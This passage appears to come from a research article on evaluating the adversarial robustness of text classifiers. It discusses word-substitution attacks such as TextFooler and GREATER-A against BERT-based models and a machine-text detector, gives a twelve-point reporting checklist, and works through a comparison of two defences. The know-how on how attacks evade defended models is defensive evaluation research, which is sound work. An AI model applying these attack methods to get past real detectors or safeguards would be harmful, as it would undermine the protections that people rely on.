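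Much of this would work for text. A benchmark could fix the test texts and the constraints, count a text as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack, keep the models public, and lower a model's score whenever someone finds a better attack. A rule on randomness would also be useful. PURE relies on a randomised calculation, and Wang, Xiao and colleagues suspect that its unpredictability hinders attackers. When they used an exact calculation instead, accuracy under TextFooler fell from 30.37% to 24.49% on SST-2. On MRPC it fell from 17.22% to 3.86%, close to the undefended model's 2.32%, although clean accuracy dropped as well. Their paper describes no test with repeated queries, so part of the published gain may be noise that an attacker could average out by repeating each query.

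The limit on permitted changes is harder to transfer to text. A program can check an image against the 8-step limit by subtraction. Checking a text takes word vectors, a sentence encoder and perhaps a grammar checker, and using a different version of any of them changes which edits the attack may make. A pixel change that small almost never alters what a picture shows, but replacing a single word with a synonym can alter the correct label, and how often this happens depends on the task. A text benchmark would therefore need separate limits for each task and people to check samples of the output. AutoAttack also relies mainly on gradients, which it can use to adjust all the pixels at once, while attacks on text must choose among separate words.

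### How good is the attack?

A fixed suite overestimates robustness when its attacks miss adversarial examples that a better search would find. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2025) compares attacks on image classifiers. It gives each attack the same number of calls to the model and compares its result with the best result from any of the attacks. Only a few of the more than 100 implementations consistently outperformed the rest, and some had bugs that kept them from finding better solutions or from running at all.

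A simple version of this idea would work for text. If B_j is the set of texts that attack j flips, the share of known failures that it finds is

F_j = |B_j| / |B_1 ∪ B_2 ∪ … ∪ B_m|,

where the denominator counts the texts that at least one of the m attacks flips.

The results of Li, Zhang and colleagues suggest how far this share can fall when a defence is added. Against the undefended detector, TextFooler flips 72.29% of the texts and GREATER-A flips 96.58%, so TextFooler finds between 72% and 75% of the known failures. Against the defended detector, GREATER-D, TextFooler flips 6.11% and GREATER-A flips 46.08%, so TextFooler finds at most 13% of the known failures. PWWS, BERT-Attack, A2T and T-PGD have success rates between 5.09% and 5.91%. Someone who tested GREATER-D with only TextFooler and those four attacks could have concluded that it was almost immune, even though GREATER-A succeeds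 nearly half the time and GREATER-D was trained against it.

Part of the gap may come from differences in the attacks' rules, since GREATER-A takes its replacements from a language model rather than a list of synonyms. A change in meaning would matter less here than for film reviews, because a machine-written text with a few altered words is still machine-written. Either way, the average over all six attacks, 12.42%, is the expected result for an attacker who picks a method at random, but a real attacker would pick GREATER-A.

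### A reporting checklist

1. State which model the attack searched against. RMLM's score on AG News under BERT-Attack is 44.4% or 70.7% depending on the answer.
2. For a static set, name the victim models and state whether the set keeps the texts on which the attack failed. Otherwise readers can't tell what the percentage is a percentage of.
3. Mark every copied figure and name its source, so that readers can find its attack limits and catch errors such as SAFER's 9.5%.
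4. Give the toolkit's version and every setting that differs from the default, because "TextFooler" alone can mean attacks of very different strength.
5. List the constraints in full, with thresholds and the encoder that measures similarity, and apply them to every attack in a comparison. They define the set of rewordings that the accuracy refers to.
6. Give the query budget, the average number of queries, and whether that average includes failed attacks. Tripling a small budget multiplied TextFooler's success rate by five.
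7. Print three counts: texts tested, texts correct before the attack, and texts flipped. All the usual rates follow from them, and a 0% based on seven attempts becomes obvious.
8. Train each model, including the undefended one, with several seeds and give the range. Repeating an experiment has moved scores by more than four points.
9. State whether the model's output is random, rounded or unusually confident, and what the attack did about it. A stalled search looks just like robustness.
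10. Report each attack separately, then the share of texts that survive all of them, since an attacker can choose the method that works.
11. Have people label a sample of the successful examples, mixed with unaltered texts. Ten volunteers gave MR sentences from Guo and colleagues' comparison of five attacks their original label only 62.8% to 70.4% of the time. With no unaltered sentences for comparison, part of that could be ordinary human error. If people label 89% of unaltered reviews correctly, as in the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues, between 24% and 34% of the correct labels had changed.
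12. Publish the altered texts and the result for each one. Others can then test new models on them and compare two defences text by text.

The last item also makes small differences easier to judge. Suppose two defences face attacks on the same N texts, and b texts survive only with the first defence and c only with the second. The difference in accuracy is (b − c)/N, with a standard error of about

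√(b + c − (b − c)²/N) / N.

With N = 1,000, b = 80 and c = 40, the difference is 4 points and its standard error is 1.1 points. A reader who knew only the two accuracies, 45% and 41%, would have to treat them as coming from independent samples. The standard error would then be 2.2 points, and the reader could not rule out chance as the explanation for the difference.

### A worked decision: 90.6% against 45.3%

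On IMDB under TextFooler, Bouri and Saoud report 90.6% for GBM, and TextDefender reports 45.3% for FreeLB++. Does GBM make BERT more robust than FreeLB++ does?

| Difference | GBM | FreeLB++ | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol | Unclear | Targeted | Forbids comparison until the authors clarify it |
| Cap on words changed | None | 10% | Forbids subtracting one score from the other; rerun |
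| Model | Apparently frozen BERT feeding a recurrent network | Fine-tuned BERT | Forbids crediting the defence with the gap; add an undefended control for each |
| Clean accuracy | 92.1% | 93.2% | Correctable: attack success rates are 1.6% and 51.4% |
| Number of texts | 500 | 1,000 | Correctable: the gap has a standard error of 2.0 points |
| Training runs | Not stated | Not stated | Not correctable, but unlikely to explain 45 points |

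The missing cap should, if anything, count in GBM's favour, because its attacker probably had more freedom. This holds only if the attack searched against GBM and the search worked. GBM's training discourages the changes in output that TextFooler uses to guide its search, so a success rate of 1.6% could mean either that few harmful rewordings exist or that the search failed to find them. Bouri and Saoud write that a low GBM makes it hard for search-driven attacks to identify effective changes, which is consistent with both explanations.

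An evaluator can first run the test that takes the least effort, which is to attack an undefended copy of the GBM model, give the resulting texts to the defended one, and check whether accuracy falls clearly below 90.6%. If it does, the direct attack had stalled or had never searched against GBM at all. If it doesn't, either problem is still possible.

The full rerun needs four models: GBM, FreeLB++ and an undefended version of each architecture. All four should be tested on the same 500 reviews under the same constraints, with three seeds each and their confidence rescaled before the attack. Jin and colleagues recorded 1,134 queries per review for TextFooler against BERT, and at that rate the rerun would take about 6.8 million queries. If GBM then beats both FreeLB++ and its own undefended control with every seed, the improvement is due to the defence. If the control scores nearly as high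 as GBM, most of the 90.6% came from the architecture.
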